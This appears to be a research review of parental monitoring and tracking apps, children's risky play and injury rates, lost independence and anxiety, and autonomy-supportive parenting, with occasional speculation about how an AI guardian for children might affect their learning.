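Some studies have found more anxiety and behaviour problems among teenagers whose parents question them more. The likely reason, according to research reviewed by Kapetanovic, Rothenberg and colleagues, is that some teenagers, especially boys, feel that the questions invade their privacy or that their parents control them too much. In other families, the same questions can come across as interest.

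Teenagers' own reasons for what they tell their parents fit this. In interviews and surveys that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, teenagers said they confided in their parents when they thought parents had a right to know or when they might need help. They withheld what they considered their own business, what seemed unnecessary to mention (such as an evening with known friends at a known place), and whatever might lead to unwanted control. They told supportive parents more, and angry reactions to a confession did not help.

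Strict control can also lead teenagers to tell their parents less. Among Black American and Colombian teenagers in the cross-cultural study, more parental control at age 13 predicted less disclosure at 15, with coefficients of −0.25 and −0.22. The other ten groups showed no clear effect. Parents' questions predicted more disclosure among Black and Latino American teenagers. The study tested many paths in many groups, so one or two of these results are probably due to chance, and the Swedish within-family study found that control made no difference to disclosure.

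Monitoring may help even when the teenager doesn't accept it. In an American study of younger adolescents, Laird and colleagues found that mothers' questions were associated with falling delinquency when the teenager had a lot of unsupervised time or doubted that the mother had a right to ask. Perhaps teenagers who respect their parents' authority behave well whether or not anyone asks, while the ones who resent the questions are those who need them. The result may not hold up elsewhere, but it suggests that a teenager's annoyance is poor evidence that a question was useless.

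Monitoring can also fail to keep teenagers away from delinquent friends. In a Swedish study that collected reports directly from friends, parents' questions had no effect on whether teenagers chose delinquent friends or were influenced by them. Older teenagers whose parents set monitoring rules tended to choose friends who were less delinquent, but younger teenagers with such rules tended to choose friends who were more delinquent.

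Most teenagers do not want less monitoring. Cottrell, Rishel and colleagues (2015), in *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?*, asked 519 adolescents in West Virginia to compare their parent with what a "good parent" would do. About 73% thought their parent monitored them about the right amount, 16% wanted less monitoring and 10% wanted more. On specific topics, nearly a quarter wanted less attention to their phone use, and about as many wanted more attention to their health and their schoolwork.

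The adolescents who wanted more monitoring reported an average of 3.45 out of 13 risky behaviours, compared with 2.95 for those who wanted less and 1.96 for those who were content with their level of monitoring. They also told their parents the least. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show that closer monitoring would have helped them. But some of them sound like teenagers whose parents aren't paying attention, so concerns about intrusive parenting may not apply to them.

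### Tracking without asking

Tracking apps let parents check on a child without asking. *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026) describes tracking as precise, instant and almost effortless, with a stored history, but without information about feelings or reasons. A banking app may show a father that his daughter spent €30 at a railway station at eleven at night, but not that she was buying a ticket for a friend who had missed the last bus. If he asks her, she may tell him the reason or lie. But she can decide what to tell him in a conversation, while she may have no say in what a tracker shows him and may not know when he looks.

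Stattin and Kerr found that parents depend on what their children tell them, and a tracking app removes that dependence. But the link between parents' knowledge and good behaviour comes from studies in which parents learned most of what they knew from their children. If a well-informed parent is mainly a sign of a trusting relationship, or of a teenager with little to hide, then getting the same facts from a phone won't bring the same benefit.

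Many American parents use location tracking without waiting for evidence that it keeps children safe. *Digital Location Tracking of Children and Adolescents* (2024), the first review of the subject, found that between 33% and 69% of American families used it. A later American study, *Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers*, found that 76% of 2,736 families with children aged 14 to 17 used it, and that 34% of parents checked every day. Mott Poll's *Safety or Surveillance* (2026) reports that 52% of American parents still track a son or daughter aged 18 to 25 at least occasionally.

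In October 2024, Boele and colleagues surveyed 525 pairs of Dutch parents and adolescents. The adolescents were 14 years old on average. Parents reported how often they checked the school's online portal, their child's location and their child's bank account. Parents and adolescents both described the parenting, and the adolescents reported on their own well-being.

| | Parents who ever track | At least several times a week | Link with overprotection, parent's account | Link with overprotection, adolescent's account |
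|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 96.4% | 48.0% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Location | 65.7% | 29.1% | 0.18 | 0.06 (could be chance) |
| Bank account | 90.1% | 13.1% | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Almost all parents (99.6%) tracked something, but this figure includes parents who just looked up their child's grades a few times a year, much as earlier generations read school reports. Only 3.4% of parents checked their child's location several times a day.

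Adolescents mostly accepted being monitored. The majority had no objection to monitoring of school and money. About a quarter called location tracking "not okay", and 28% found all three kinds of monitoring entirely acceptable. Both location tracking and acceptance of it had risen since 2019, when the same research project surveyed a smaller group of 175 pairs. Perhaps teenagers get used to tracking when their friends' parents do it too. If so, their acceptance reflects how normal tracking has become, so it isn't evidence that tracking is harmless.

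Parents tracked location slightly more often as their children got older. Boele and colleagues suggest that once teenagers spend more time out of the house, parents start to worry about where they are. Parents also tracked adolescents in lower school tracks more often in all three areas.

As the table shows, more overprotective parents tracked more, but the links are small, and the adolescents' accounts don't confirm the link for location tracking. A parent can check a phone often without seeming overprotective to the child. Parents seem to track for fairly specific reasons. Those who were anxious in general did not track more than others, but those who saw the world as dangerous did (correlations of 0.14 to 0.17), as did those who found uncertainty hard to bear (0.09 to 0.13). Each of these explains less than 3% of the variation in tracking, so many parents without these worries also track.

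Six months later, 271 of the adolescents reported how often they believed their parents looked. About half of the parent-adolescent pairs agreed. Where they differed, the adolescent often overestimated, and only 4% to 7% thought they weren't tracked when they were. Deterrence depends on adolescents believing they are tracked, so the conditions for it were in place in most of these families, however the parents actually used the app.

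### What a missing link with well-being can show

The most relevant finding for worried parents is that how often parents tracked their adolescents had no robust link with the adolescents' anxiety, depressive symptoms, feelings of having no say in their own lives, or pressure from schoolwork. Checks on the bank account were linked to lower anxiety, but that link disappeared after adjusting for age, sex and education.

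This result counts against the strongest warnings about surveillance. If frequent tracking made most teenagers miserable, a sample of 525 pairs would have been large enough to show it. An earlier American study by Burnell and colleagues also found no link between location tracking and emotional or behaviour problems.

Boele and colleagues could still have missed a small link. With 525 pairs, chance alone can move a simple correlation by nearly 0.09 in either direction. Their estimate for location tracking and depressive symptoms was 0.07, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.16. The upper end matches the 0.16 that Hu and colleagues found between overparenting and anxiety. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because Boele and colleagues tested anxiety, depression and lack of autonomy together, and these three overlap so heavily that it is hard to estimate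 each one separately.

A survey could also find no correlation between tracking and teenagers' wellbeing even when tracking affects it. Parents may check the phone more often when a teenager is unhappy. If the checks then make the teenager feel a little safer, the two effects could cancel out and hide the benefit. If parents instead check less when a teenager is struggling, the survey could hide a harm. Only a study that followed the same families over time, or assigned some of them to stop tracking, could tell these cases apart.

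An average may hide differences between families as well. Location tracking might reassure a nervous thirteen-year-old and infuriate her brother of seventeen.

In their survey, Boele and colleagues recorded how often parents checked the tracking app. A parent who switches tracking on but never opens the app therefore counts as someone who never tracks, although the teenager may be changing her plans because tracking is on. The survey also measured well-being and didn't ask about drinking, crime, accidents or emergencies, so its results can't show whether tracking protects anyone.

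The American study of 2,736 families did measure behaviour. Teenagers whose parents checked their location several times a day had markedly more behaviour problems. Warmth was highest and conflict lowest in families where parents checked about once a week. Compared with those parents, both the parents who checked several times a day and those who rarely or never checked had lower incomes and less education, and were less often married.

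This peak in the middle may help explain why other studies find no link. The usual calculations look for a steady rise or fall, so they can miss a pattern that rises and then falls. It would still be a mistake to read "once a week" as a recommendation. A mother who checks six times a day may be doing so because her son has already been in trouble with the police, and one who checks weekly may have an easy teenager and a stable life.

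In the same study, families functioned better where parents tracked openly than where they tracked covertly. This could be because secrecy damages trust, or because parents resort to secret tracking once trust has gone.

Tracking has a clearer effect on parents, by their own account. In the Mott Poll, 95% of parents who tracked an adult son or daughter said it helped them worry less, and 23% said it sometimes made them more anxious, though the same parent can feel both. Parents' main reasons for tracking were peace of mind (68%) and emergencies (64%). The poll surveyed only parents and did not check whether tracking had ever helped in an emergency.

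### Software that blocks as well as watches

A British Academy paper led by Hertog lists three functions of digital monitoring tools: restricting what a child can use or see, monitoring what the child does online, and tracking where the child is. Parental control apps usually combine the first two. A group of computer scientists in the United States has studied these apps for about a decade.

*Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the features of 75 Android apps for teenagers' online safety. Of those features, 89% gave control to the parent, nearly always by monitoring or restricting the teenager. Very few helped teenagers notice a risk or manage it themselves. Many apps let parents read text messages and browsing histories in detail.

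*Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh et al., 2018) analysed 736 reviews that children had written of 37 parental monitoring apps, and 76% of the reviews gave a single star. The children complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. Angry users are more likely to write reviews, so these reviews show problems the apps can cause but not what most children think of them.

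The better evidence on safety comes from Ghosh and colleagues' *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018), a survey of 215 parents and their teenagers aged 13 to 17. Parents who gave their teenagers little autonomy were the most likely to use control apps, and teenagers under more parental control had encountered more online risks. The apps may not have caused those risks, because teenagers who had been victims online or had trouble with their peers were also more likely to have an app on their phone, and many parents presumably installed it afterwards. But these data show no sign that the apps protect teenagers.

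Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) argues that consent separates collaborative oversight from controlling surveillance. Tracking can deter young people who know about it, even if they haven't consented to it. Many families don't meet the consent standard even with grown-up children. In the Mott Poll, 96% of the parents who tracked said their son or daughter knew about it, but only 54% had offered the option to refuse.

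A bolder idea is to let parents and children oversee each other. In *From Parental Control to Joint Family Oversight*, Akter and colleagues (2022) built an Android app called CO-oPS that shows every member of a group which apps the others have installed and what those apps may access, such as the camera or microphone. Members can hide any app they want to keep private. The researchers had 19 pairs of parents and teenagers try the app and discuss it.

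Parents and teenagers both liked being able to see each other's apps, because it gave them something to talk about. Most of them, including the parents, had given little thought to safety or privacy before installing an app or granting it permissions. The teenagers were less keen on joint oversight than their parents, and felt it wasn't their place to monitor their parents even when they knew more about phones. The trial was short and included only nineteen pairs, so it can show how families react to such an app but not whether it makes anyone safer.

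Many families already do something similar. About half of the parents in the Mott Poll said that their grown-up child tracked them, and in 90% of those cases the tracking was mutual. Mutual tracking may well feel fairer, and it gives parents some idea of what being tracked is like, but it doesn't make a father and his fourteen-year-old daughter equals. If he sees that she is at a party, he can fetch her or keep her in the next weekend, while she can only ask him about it if she sees that he is still at the pub.

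## What do children learn from taking risks, and at what cost in injuries?

A parent with a tracking app can see that a child is in the park, but still has to decide whether she may climb the tall tree. Children who take more risks in play seem to gain some enjoyment and confidence, and those allowed to roam alone get more exercise. Few are seriously hurt. Small risks may also teach children to judge bigger ones. This is the most important claim for safety, and it is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it.

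*Risky play* means exciting physical play with an uncertain outcome and some chance of injury. Ellen Beate Hansen Sandseter, a Norwegian researcher, watched children play, interviewed them, and sorted what they did into six categories. Later work added two. *Associations between Children's Risky Play and ECEC Outdoor Play Spaces and Materials* lists all eight: play at heights, at speed, with dangerous tools such as saws, near dangerous elements such as water or fire, rough-and-tumble play, exploring alone, crashing into things for fun, and watching older children do something daring. The nine-year-old's walk to her friend's house counts as exploring alone. Researchers call children's freedom to get around without an adult *independent mobility*.

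*What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?* (Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes risks from hazards. A *risk* is a challenge that a child can recognise, weigh up and decide about, while a *hazard* is a danger that the child can't assess and that brings no clear benefit. A high branch is a risk, because she can see how high it is and climb down again, but a rotten branch that looks sound is a hazard. On her walk, a dog on a lead is a risk and a van reversing out from behind a hedge is a hazard. The distinction also depends on age, since a pond that a ten-year-old swimmer can judge is a hazard to a toddler.

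Playground safety rules remove some dangers that children wouldn't miss, such as gaps that could trap their heads. Strangulation and trapped heads were once the main causes of death on playgrounds and have become extremely rare. But Canadian standards also limit the height of climbing frames, which takes away a danger that children can see for themselves and enjoy.

### How a risk might teach

The first proposed benefit is practice in judging danger. *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which a teacher at a Canadian forest kindergarten described what children did before climbing a tree. They made sure an adult was near, checked the ground for hazards, and wiggled the low branches to see whether they would hold. A child who does this often should get better at it, but she misses the practice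 when an adult judges the danger for her.

Risky play may also reduce children's fears. Someone who avoids a frightening thing never finds out that it is usually harmless, so they stay afraid. A girl who crosses the road whenever she sees a dog will go on believing that dogs bite. Sandseter and Leif Kennair have proposed that each kind of risky play reduces a matching fear, with climbing reducing fear of heights and getting briefly lost reducing fear of separation. *Adventurous Play as a Mechanism for Reducing Risk for Childhood Anxiety* cites a long-term study consistent with this idea, in which children who had hurt themselves falling from a height were less likely than others to fear heights at 18. However, bold children climb more and therefore fall more, so the same result could appear even if falling did not reduce their fear.

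A child may also gain confidence from coping alone. Ramsden and colleagues quote a four-year-old who had struggled about two metres up a thin tree and said to himself, "I really did dare that!" Such confidence might spread to activities unrelated to climbing, whereas losing a fear should mostly affect that fear and closely related ones.

These explanations imply different things about an adult or machine that stays close. A girl's fear of dogs can fade while her father stands beside her, but she only practises judging the dog if he keeps quiet. If she thinks she managed because he was there, she may gain little confidence. A smartwatch that can summon help could have the same effect on her confidence, though this is a guess.

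### What changes when schools allow more risk

Brussoni and colleagues found 21 relevant papers and concluded that the effects of risky play were positive overall. Ramsden and colleagues, whose team includes some of the same researchers, searched again up to May 2026 and found 74 studies. They are more cautious, calling the associations promising but the evidence too weak for firm conclusions.

That caution is justified because only 4 of the 48 purely quantitative studies were rated high quality, and the effects were consistently small. The studies also differed too much for their results to be averaged, so Ramsden and colleagues counted how many found effects in each direction. This method gives a study of 16 children the same weight as one of 13,169.

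The most consistent result is that children who take more risks in play tend to be more physically active. Of 23 studies that measured physical activity, 18 found this link, two found no link and three suggested the opposite. Most of those 18 measured independent mobility, for which the link is close to true by definition, because a child who is allowed to walk to school alone will probably walk more than one whose parents drive her.

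Randomised trials offer stronger evidence because chance determines which children get the extra risk. The review includes five reports from such trials, but four of them come from only two projects.

*The Sydney playground project* set out a plan to recruit 12 primary schools and change the playgrounds at six of them for 13 weeks. The researchers put out loose materials that were not toys and held sessions with parents and teachers about the benefits of letting children try things that might not work out. The study included 221 children aged five to seven. According to Ramsden and colleagues, those in the changed playgrounds became more active. Their measured social skills did not improve significantly, although teachers reported fewer behaviour problems. One incident needed medical attention, and injuries were no more frequent than usual.

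The other is New Zealand's PLAY study. *Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Adventurous Play in Schools* describes how schools in the study added loose parts, cut back their rules and gave children more chances for risk and challenge. The study was much larger, with 840 children aged six to nine, but its results were more disappointing. Ramsden and colleagues class the result for physical activity as negative. Body measurements such as weight for height did not change, and neither did social outcomes. Children reported being happier at school after two years, though there was no significant difference after one.

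Ramsden and colleagues suggest that activity meters miss climbing and lifting, and that children slow down when they have to balance. They may well be right, but the Sydney researchers recorded a gain in activity with the same kind of meter. A third trial, with 197 preschool children in Canada, found no consistent change in activity and no improvement in movement skills.

None of these trials measured whether children became better at judging danger, though teachers and principals say they did. At one New Zealand school, a rolling tyre knocked a child over, and the principal recalled that afterwards everyone knew to look out for tyres. These accounts are plausible, but the adults who gave them had often helped to run the programme, and staff at schools where it went badly might be less likely to share their experiences.

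Only one intervention study in the review measured judgement. Lavrysen and colleagues ran a 14-week programme of risky play in a study of 76 children aged four to six, some of whom served as a comparison group without random assignment. Children in the programme got better at spotting dangers in pictures on a computer, but when observers watched them on a real playground, they handled risk no better than the comparison group.

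### Bold children at a virtual kerb

In a newer study of judgement in traffic, Mariana Brussoni, Sandseter and colleagues gave virtual-reality headsets to 424 children aged 7 to 11, 361 in Norway and 63 in Canada. Each child first had three minutes to explore a virtual structure of beams and pillars up to 1.5 metres high, while the researchers recorded how fast and how high the child went. Then the child had to cross a cycle path and a street, six times in all.

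Dolan (2026) reports in *Risky play helps children develop real-world safety skills* that the children spent an average of 107 seconds assessing the traffic over six crossings. The boldest spent about 68 seconds less than the most cautious but had no more collisions or near-misses.

The title of UBC's *Kids who take risks at play make faster, smarter decisions in traffic* (2026) overstates the study's findings. Bold children decided faster, but they made dangerous crossings about as often as cautious children. The study also measured how boldly a child behaved that day, not how much risky play the child had had over the years. Some children may simply be quick and confident by temperament, both at play and in traffic.

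Norwegian children were bolder than Canadian ones. This fits the idea that experience matters, because Norway's schools encourage outdoor independence. But all the Canadian children came from one school known for encouraging risky play, so the sample can't show much about Canadian children in general, and the true gap between the countries may be larger.

### Does adventurous play make children less anxious?

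The main survey evidence comes from Britain, where Dodd, Nesbit and FitzGibbon (2022) studied 2,346 children aged 5 to 11 for *Child's Play*. Those who played more adventurously had fewer signs of anxiety and low mood and were more cheerful, though Ramsden and colleagues note that some of these links appeared only in lower-income families. Adventurous play may matter more to children whose parents can't pay for clubs and holidays, or the pattern may be due to chance.

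Anxious children also avoid adventurous play, so part of the link must run the other way, as in the surveys of overprotective parents.

The findings are less favorable for some kinds of risky play. In nearly all of the 12 studies of play-fighting and aggression, children who play-fought more were more aggressive. Most of those studies were of low quality, and observers using older methods often couldn't tell a play fight from a real one. Two of the 12 studies found the link only among children whom their classmates rejected, which suggests that it depends on whether the other child also thinks the fight is a game.

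Camilo Ortiz, a psychologist at Long Island University, and his student Matthew Fastman tested whether independence reduces anxiety by giving more of it to four children aged 9 to 13 who had anxiety diagnoses. In exposure therapy, the standard treatment, children face what they fear in small steps. Ortiz instead asked the children to do something new each day for four weeks without adult help, and the tasks were deliberately unrelated to their fears. In an essay reprinted in After Babel's *Treating Childhood Anxiety with a Mega-Dose of Independence*, he illustrates this with a joke about sending a child who fears the dark out to buy salami.

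Let Grow's *“Independence Therapy” Could Revolutionize Anxiety Treatment for Kids* describes a girl who was too scared to sleep in her own bed. She took a city bus alone and missed her stop. Though upset, she asked the passenger next to her for help and walked two blocks back. In the last week of treatment, she slept in her own bed without anyone suggesting it. Anxiety fell in all four children treated, including one who stopped after two of the five sessions.

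These stories are encouraging, but four children are too few to show that the treatment works. Families tend to seek help when problems are at their worst, so some improvement is likely whatever the therapist does. Parents also came to the sessions and may have changed in other ways. Let Grow is also the campaign group whose school programme inspired the therapy. In a separate account, Ortiz still cites only pilot studies. A proper trial would randomly assign anxious children to independence tasks, exposure therapy or a waiting list, and compare the groups some months later.

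If such a trial succeeded, it would matter a good deal for an AI guardian, because missing the stop seems to have been the useful part of the girl's experience. Ortiz told Let Grow that he was hoping for things to go wrong. A guardian that buzzed on her wrist one stop early would have spared her the distress, but perhaps also kept her from discovering that she could cope with it.

### How often do children get hurt?

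Most injuries in risky play are minor and need little or no treatment, but the more serious ones put thousands of children in hospital each year. Brussoni and colleagues report that about 2,500 Canadian children aged 14 and under are hospitalized each year after playground falls, 81% of them with fractures. In the United States, emergency departments treated more than 2.1 million injuries from playground equipment over ten years. About 6,000 children a year were admitted, roughly 3% of those treated.

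Among Canadian children aged 1 to 13, the rate of hospital stays for playground injuries fell from 45.8 per 100,000 in 1994/95 to 32.7 in 2011/12. At the later rate, a child has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of such a stay in a year. Safer playgrounds could explain the fall, but so could less play, because these rates are per child and not per hour of play. If, for illustration, the average child spent 70 hours a year on playgrounds at the start of that period and 50 at the end, there would be one hospital stay for roughly every 153,000 hours of play in both years, and the whole decline would come from children playing less. Under similar safety policies, rates stayed about level in the United States and rose in the Netherlands.

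Children who take more risks probably get hurt more, at least in small ways. Ramsden and colleagues found only one quantitative study of injury, which covered 862 children aged three to five. Those who tried more kinds of risky play had more injuries, though there was little difference among children with good self-control. The bolder children in the virtual playground also fell more often. Ramsden and colleagues nevertheless rate the overall evidence on injury as mildly favourable to risky play, mainly because parents and educators in interviews described injuries as few or minor. Interviews are weak evidence on this question, because researchers can count injuries directly.

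Small injuries might prevent serious ones, because a child who has fallen off a low wall may take more care on a high one. Ramsden and colleagues acknowledge that no study has followed children for long enough to trace the full path from minor injuries to greater care to fewer serious injuries. If minor injuries do have this effect, a guardian that prevented every scraped knee might leave a child in more danger at fifteen.

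Close supervision seems to reduce injuries in children up to about ten. One study that Brussoni and colleagues describe compared injured children aged two to six at an emergency department with similar children who were there for an illness. The parents of the ill children had been supervising them more closely. Children aged 7 to 10 had fewer injuries if their parents told them what to do without being asked or disliked letting them out of sight. Overprotection may provide some physical safety, regardless of its effect on a child's mood.

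In this research, *supervision* means actively watching and listening to a child, and *monitoring* means having only a general idea of what the child is doing. Only supervision was associated with fewer injuries. This suggests that a location tracker wouldn't prevent many falls, since knowing roughly where a child is doesn't let a parent catch her. An AI guardian that could see a loose branch and warn her in time might do better, but it would be supervising her as closely as an anxious parent would.

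### Traffic and water

Cars and deep water kill far more children than climbing frames do, and children can't safely learn about them through small mistakes, because the first mistake may be fatal. Even in US national parks, which have cliffs and rivers, vehicle crashes were the most common cause of fatal injury. Brussoni and colleagues cite 46 fatal injuries among children and young people over two years, when the parks had 542 million visitors. Vehicle crashes caused about nine of the deaths (20%), hiking and climbing about seven (16%) and swimming about five (11%).

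On the virtual street, only 27% of the 7- to 11-year-olds crossed safely all six times, although the vehicles moved at just 18 kilometres an hour and the traffic thinned out the longer a child waited. Real cars often go two or three times as fast. The children knew that nothing could hurt them, which may have made them careless. Still, these results are a reason to let a nine-year-old practise crossing with an adult beside her before she does it alone, much as many places let new drivers take on harder conditions in stages.

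### Did lost independence make children anxious?

Children have lost independence. In England, 86% of children aged 7 to 11 were allowed to travel to school without an adult in 1971, compared with 35% in 1990 and 25% in 2010. In an American survey, 70% of mothers said they had played outdoors every day as children, but only 31% said their own children did. The mothers may have overestimated how often they played outdoors, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

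Let Grow cofounder Lenore Skenazy, psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Peter Gray, and others argue that this loss made young people more anxious. In After Babel's account, community life weakened first, children then lost free play in the 1980s and 1990s, and smartphones arrived in the early 2010s. The strengths of the argument are that the change was large and affected most children, and that the proposed mechanisms are believable.

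The timing fits this explanation poorly, though. The share of English children allowed this independence fell by 61 percentage points between 1971 and 2010, and 51 of those points had gone by 1990. The rise in depression among young American adults discussed earlier happened between 2009 and 2017. People aged 18 to 25 in 2009 were in primary school mostly in the 1990s, and those aged 18 to 25 in 2017 mostly in the 2000s. If American childhoods changed at anything like the English pace, both groups grew up after most of the independence had gone, so its loss can't explain much of the difference in depression between them. Defenders of the explanation could answer that American children lost their freedom later, or that phones harmed a generation that was already fragile, though the second answer attributes much of the rise to phones.

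Evidence on individual children is limited and contradictory. Ramsden and colleagues found only two quantitative studies of independent mobility and mental health. In one, which surveyed the parents of 2,291 children aged 7 to 10, children who were allowed to go further from home were less distressed, but permission to do particular things alone made no difference. In the other, with 281 children, those allowed to cross roads alone were less happy, probably because they missed having company on the way to school. Walking to school alone may count as independence, as roaming with friends does, but it seems less enjoyable.

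The link between overprotection and anxiety is also too small to explain much of the rise in anxiety, but lost independence could matter in other ways, such as leaving children with fewer friends on the street to play with. Lost independence probably explains some of the rise, though its share seems more likely to be small than large.

Even a successful trial of Ortiz's therapy wouldn't settle this, because a treatment can work without reversing the cause. It also wouldn't make the streets safe. One parent in Toronto, commenting on Ortiz's essay, agreed with most of the advice but feared the size and speed of modern cars more than everything else combined. That fear is reasonable, given what happened at the virtual kerb.

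### Do small risks online teach anything?

None of the trials or reviews described here covers the internet, so we can't assume their results apply there. Children can see some online risks, as they can see how tall a tree is. A twelve-year-old who joins a game with strangers can notice the talk turning nasty, leave, and recognise the signs sooner next time. Other dangers are harder to see, like a rotten branch. An adult posing as a thirteen-year-old takes care to look harmless, and a private photo can't be taken back once it's sent.

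The closest evidence is Ghosh and colleagues' finding that teenagers under more parental control had encountered more risks online. These teenagers may have lacked practice in handling risks, or their parents may have been reacting to earlier trouble. A trial could test these explanations by giving some families software that blocks risky messages and others software that points out the warning signs but leaves the decision to the teenager. Researchers would then need to turn the software off and compare how the two groups handled a staged approach from a stranger.

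## What is autonomy-supportive parenting, and does it work?

Autonomy-supportive parents guide their children without taking over. Software can do the same by pointing out the warning signs in a message and then letting a teenager decide what to do. Children of autonomy-supportive parents tend to be happier, though it is unclear how much of this is due to the parenting. When researchers taught autonomy support to a randomly chosen half of a group of parents, those parents reported slightly better behaviour in their children than the other parents did, but no less anxiety or low mood in them.

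### Three needs

The idea of autonomy-supportive parenting comes from *self-determination theory*, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s. According to the theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs. *Parent Autonomy Support, Academic Achievement, and Psychosocial Functioning* (Vasquez, Patall and colleagues, 2015) describes these needs in children. *Autonomy* is a child's feeling that her actions are her own. *Competence* is the feeling that she can manage the task in front of her, and *relatedness* is the feeling that her family or friends accept her. Parents can support or frustrate each need.

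| Need | Parents support it with | Parents frustrate it with |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reasons, real choices, interest in the child's view | Guilt, threats, affection that depends on obedience |
| Competence | Clear rules, manageable tasks, useful feedback | Rules that keep changing, tasks far beyond the child |
| Relatedness | Warmth, time, acceptance | Coldness, rejection |

Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. A girl who asks her father to cycle with her because she wants his company is acting autonomously. If she goes alone because he called her a baby for asking, she is more independent but less autonomous.

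### A twelve-year-old wants to cycle to town

Suppose the girl from the walk is now twelve and wants to cycle into town with a friend on Saturday. Her father is worried about a busy roundabout on the way.

A controlling father might say, "Absolutely not. After the week I've had, how can you even ask?" He gives no reason and makes her feel guilty for wanting to go. A permissive father might say, "Sure, have fun." She gets freedom but no help with the roundabout.

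An autonomy-supportive father might say, "I can see why you'd like to go without me. The roundabout worries me, because drivers there often don't notice bikes. You could get off and push across at the lights, or take the canal path. Which would you rather do? And I need you home by four." He has taken her wish seriously and given her a reason and a real choice. He has also set two limits: she can't ride round the roundabout, and she has to be back by four.

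He could even refuse and still support her autonomy. If there were no safe route, he could explain why, accept that she is disappointed, and work out with her what she would need to practise before he says yes.

Discussions of parenting often confuse structure with control, partly because psychologists use "control" for two different things. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld et al., 2024) distinguishes *behavioural control*, which means firm but fair rules, from *psychological control*, which means guilt, threats and withdrawn affection. "Home by four" is behavioural control, which self-determination theory calls structure. Parents can apply psychological control without setting any rule, for example by saying, "Go if you want, but don't come crying to me."

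Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that parents don't have to choose between protection and autonomy, because they can offer choices inside safe limits. This is right about how to set limits, but parents still have to weigh safety against experience when deciding where to set them. If the father refuses kindly and with good reasons, his daughter still gets no practice at the roundabout. If he lets her go, having discussed the cars respectfully doesn't make them less dangerous.

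### What the surveys find

Vasquez and colleagues pooled 36 studies of parental autonomy support, from preschool to university. The strongest link was with psychological health, meaning self-esteem and general well-being (*r* = 0.38). Links were weaker with feeling competent (0.21), doing schoolwork out of interest or because it seemed worthwhile (0.19), and school achievement (0.11). The figure for achievement fell to about 0.08 after a correction for studies that may be missing.

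So a child whose parents score one standard deviation above average on autonomy support would be expected to have better psychological health than about 65% of children, but better grades and test scores than only about 54%. The gap could exist partly because many other things affect grades. It could also exist because children usually rated both their parents and their own well-being, and a cheerful child may rate both generously. Teachers and tests supply most of the achievement data, so a child's mood can't inflate that link in the same way.

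Bradshaw and colleagues' meta-analysis is much larger, covering 238 studies and more than 126,000 participants in 38 countries. Autonomy support correlated with well-being at 0.30, and psychological control correlated with anxiety, depression and other negative feelings at 0.26. The second figure is somewhat higher than the 0.16 to 0.20 that Hu and colleagues found for overparenting. Guilt and threats may therefore do more harm than excessive help, but the comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses used different studies and measures.

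Parents who support autonomy tend to use less psychological control, so Bradshaw and colleagues examined each with the other held constant. Autonomy support still correlated with well-being at 0.26. Psychological control still correlated with negative feelings at 0.20, but its correlation with well-being shrank to −0.07 and could be zero. If these links are causal, a father who stops making his daughter feel guilty may make her less anxious, but he would have to do more to make her happy.

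Bradshaw and colleagues found that the links did not differ significantly between regions, or between more and less individualistic or hierarchical countries. This does not support critics' argument that autonomy matters mainly in individualistic Western countries, while families elsewhere value duty and respect for authority. They explain that people can freely choose to rely on others or follow an authority they trust, so a teenager who takes her grandmother's advice because she respects her is still acting autonomously. The evidence is thin outside North America, Europe and East Asia, and there were too few studies from Africa, South America or Oceania to analyse any of those regions.

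The evidence is also thin for younger children. The link between autonomy support and well-being was strongest among adolescents, but there was too little data to estimate it for children aged 11 and under. An AI guardian that accompanied a child from the age of four would therefore be used for years at the ages these surveys cover least.

About three-quarters of the studies collected all their data at one time, so, as with overparenting, the children may be influencing their parents. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a study with three rounds of data in which gains in parents' autonomy support and gains in children's self-control each predicted the other, which suggests that parents and children influence each other.

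Another reason for caution is that psychological control was linked to more anxiety and depression when children or parents described the parenting, but not significantly when outsiders such as trained observers or teachers did. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that outsiders miss subtle pressure, such as a look that a child knows well. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if children's moods affected their ratings.

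### What happens when adults set limits differently

A classic experiment by Koestner, Ryan and colleagues (1984) avoids this problem because the researchers decided how adults spoke to the children. They asked six- and seven-year-olds to paint a picture and gave some of them rules about keeping the paints and paper tidy. One group heard the rules as orders about what they must do and what good children do. A second group heard the same rules, but the adult also explained that other children would need the materials and acknowledged that slopping paint around can be fun. A third group had no rules.

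Afterwards the children could choose whether to keep painting. Those who had heard the rules as orders painted less in their free time, enjoyed it less and made less creative pictures. Those who had heard the reasons for the rules did about as well as children with no rules, so the limits did measurable harm only when they were set in a controlling way.

This is good evidence that structure and control have different effects, at least over an afternoon. It doesn't show that years of explained rules make children happier. The adults were also strangers, and a child may find a bossy tone much harder to ignore when it comes from a parent.

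### Can parents learn it?

The most direct test of autonomy support in families used a course based on Adele Faber and Elaine Mazlish's popular book *How to Talk So Kids Will Listen & Listen So Kids Will Talk*. The book draws on the psychologist Haim Ginott, whose advice on setting limits with empathy also inspired the painting experiment.

The course teaches 30 skills over seven weekly evenings. Parents practise naming a child's feeling instead of denying it, and describing a problem ("There are boots in the middle of the hallway") instead of blaming the child. They also learn to enforce rules. In one example, a child who has been leaving food on the couch can either have a snack in the kitchen before watching television or watch without one. If the child brings the snack to the couch anyway, the parent takes it away.

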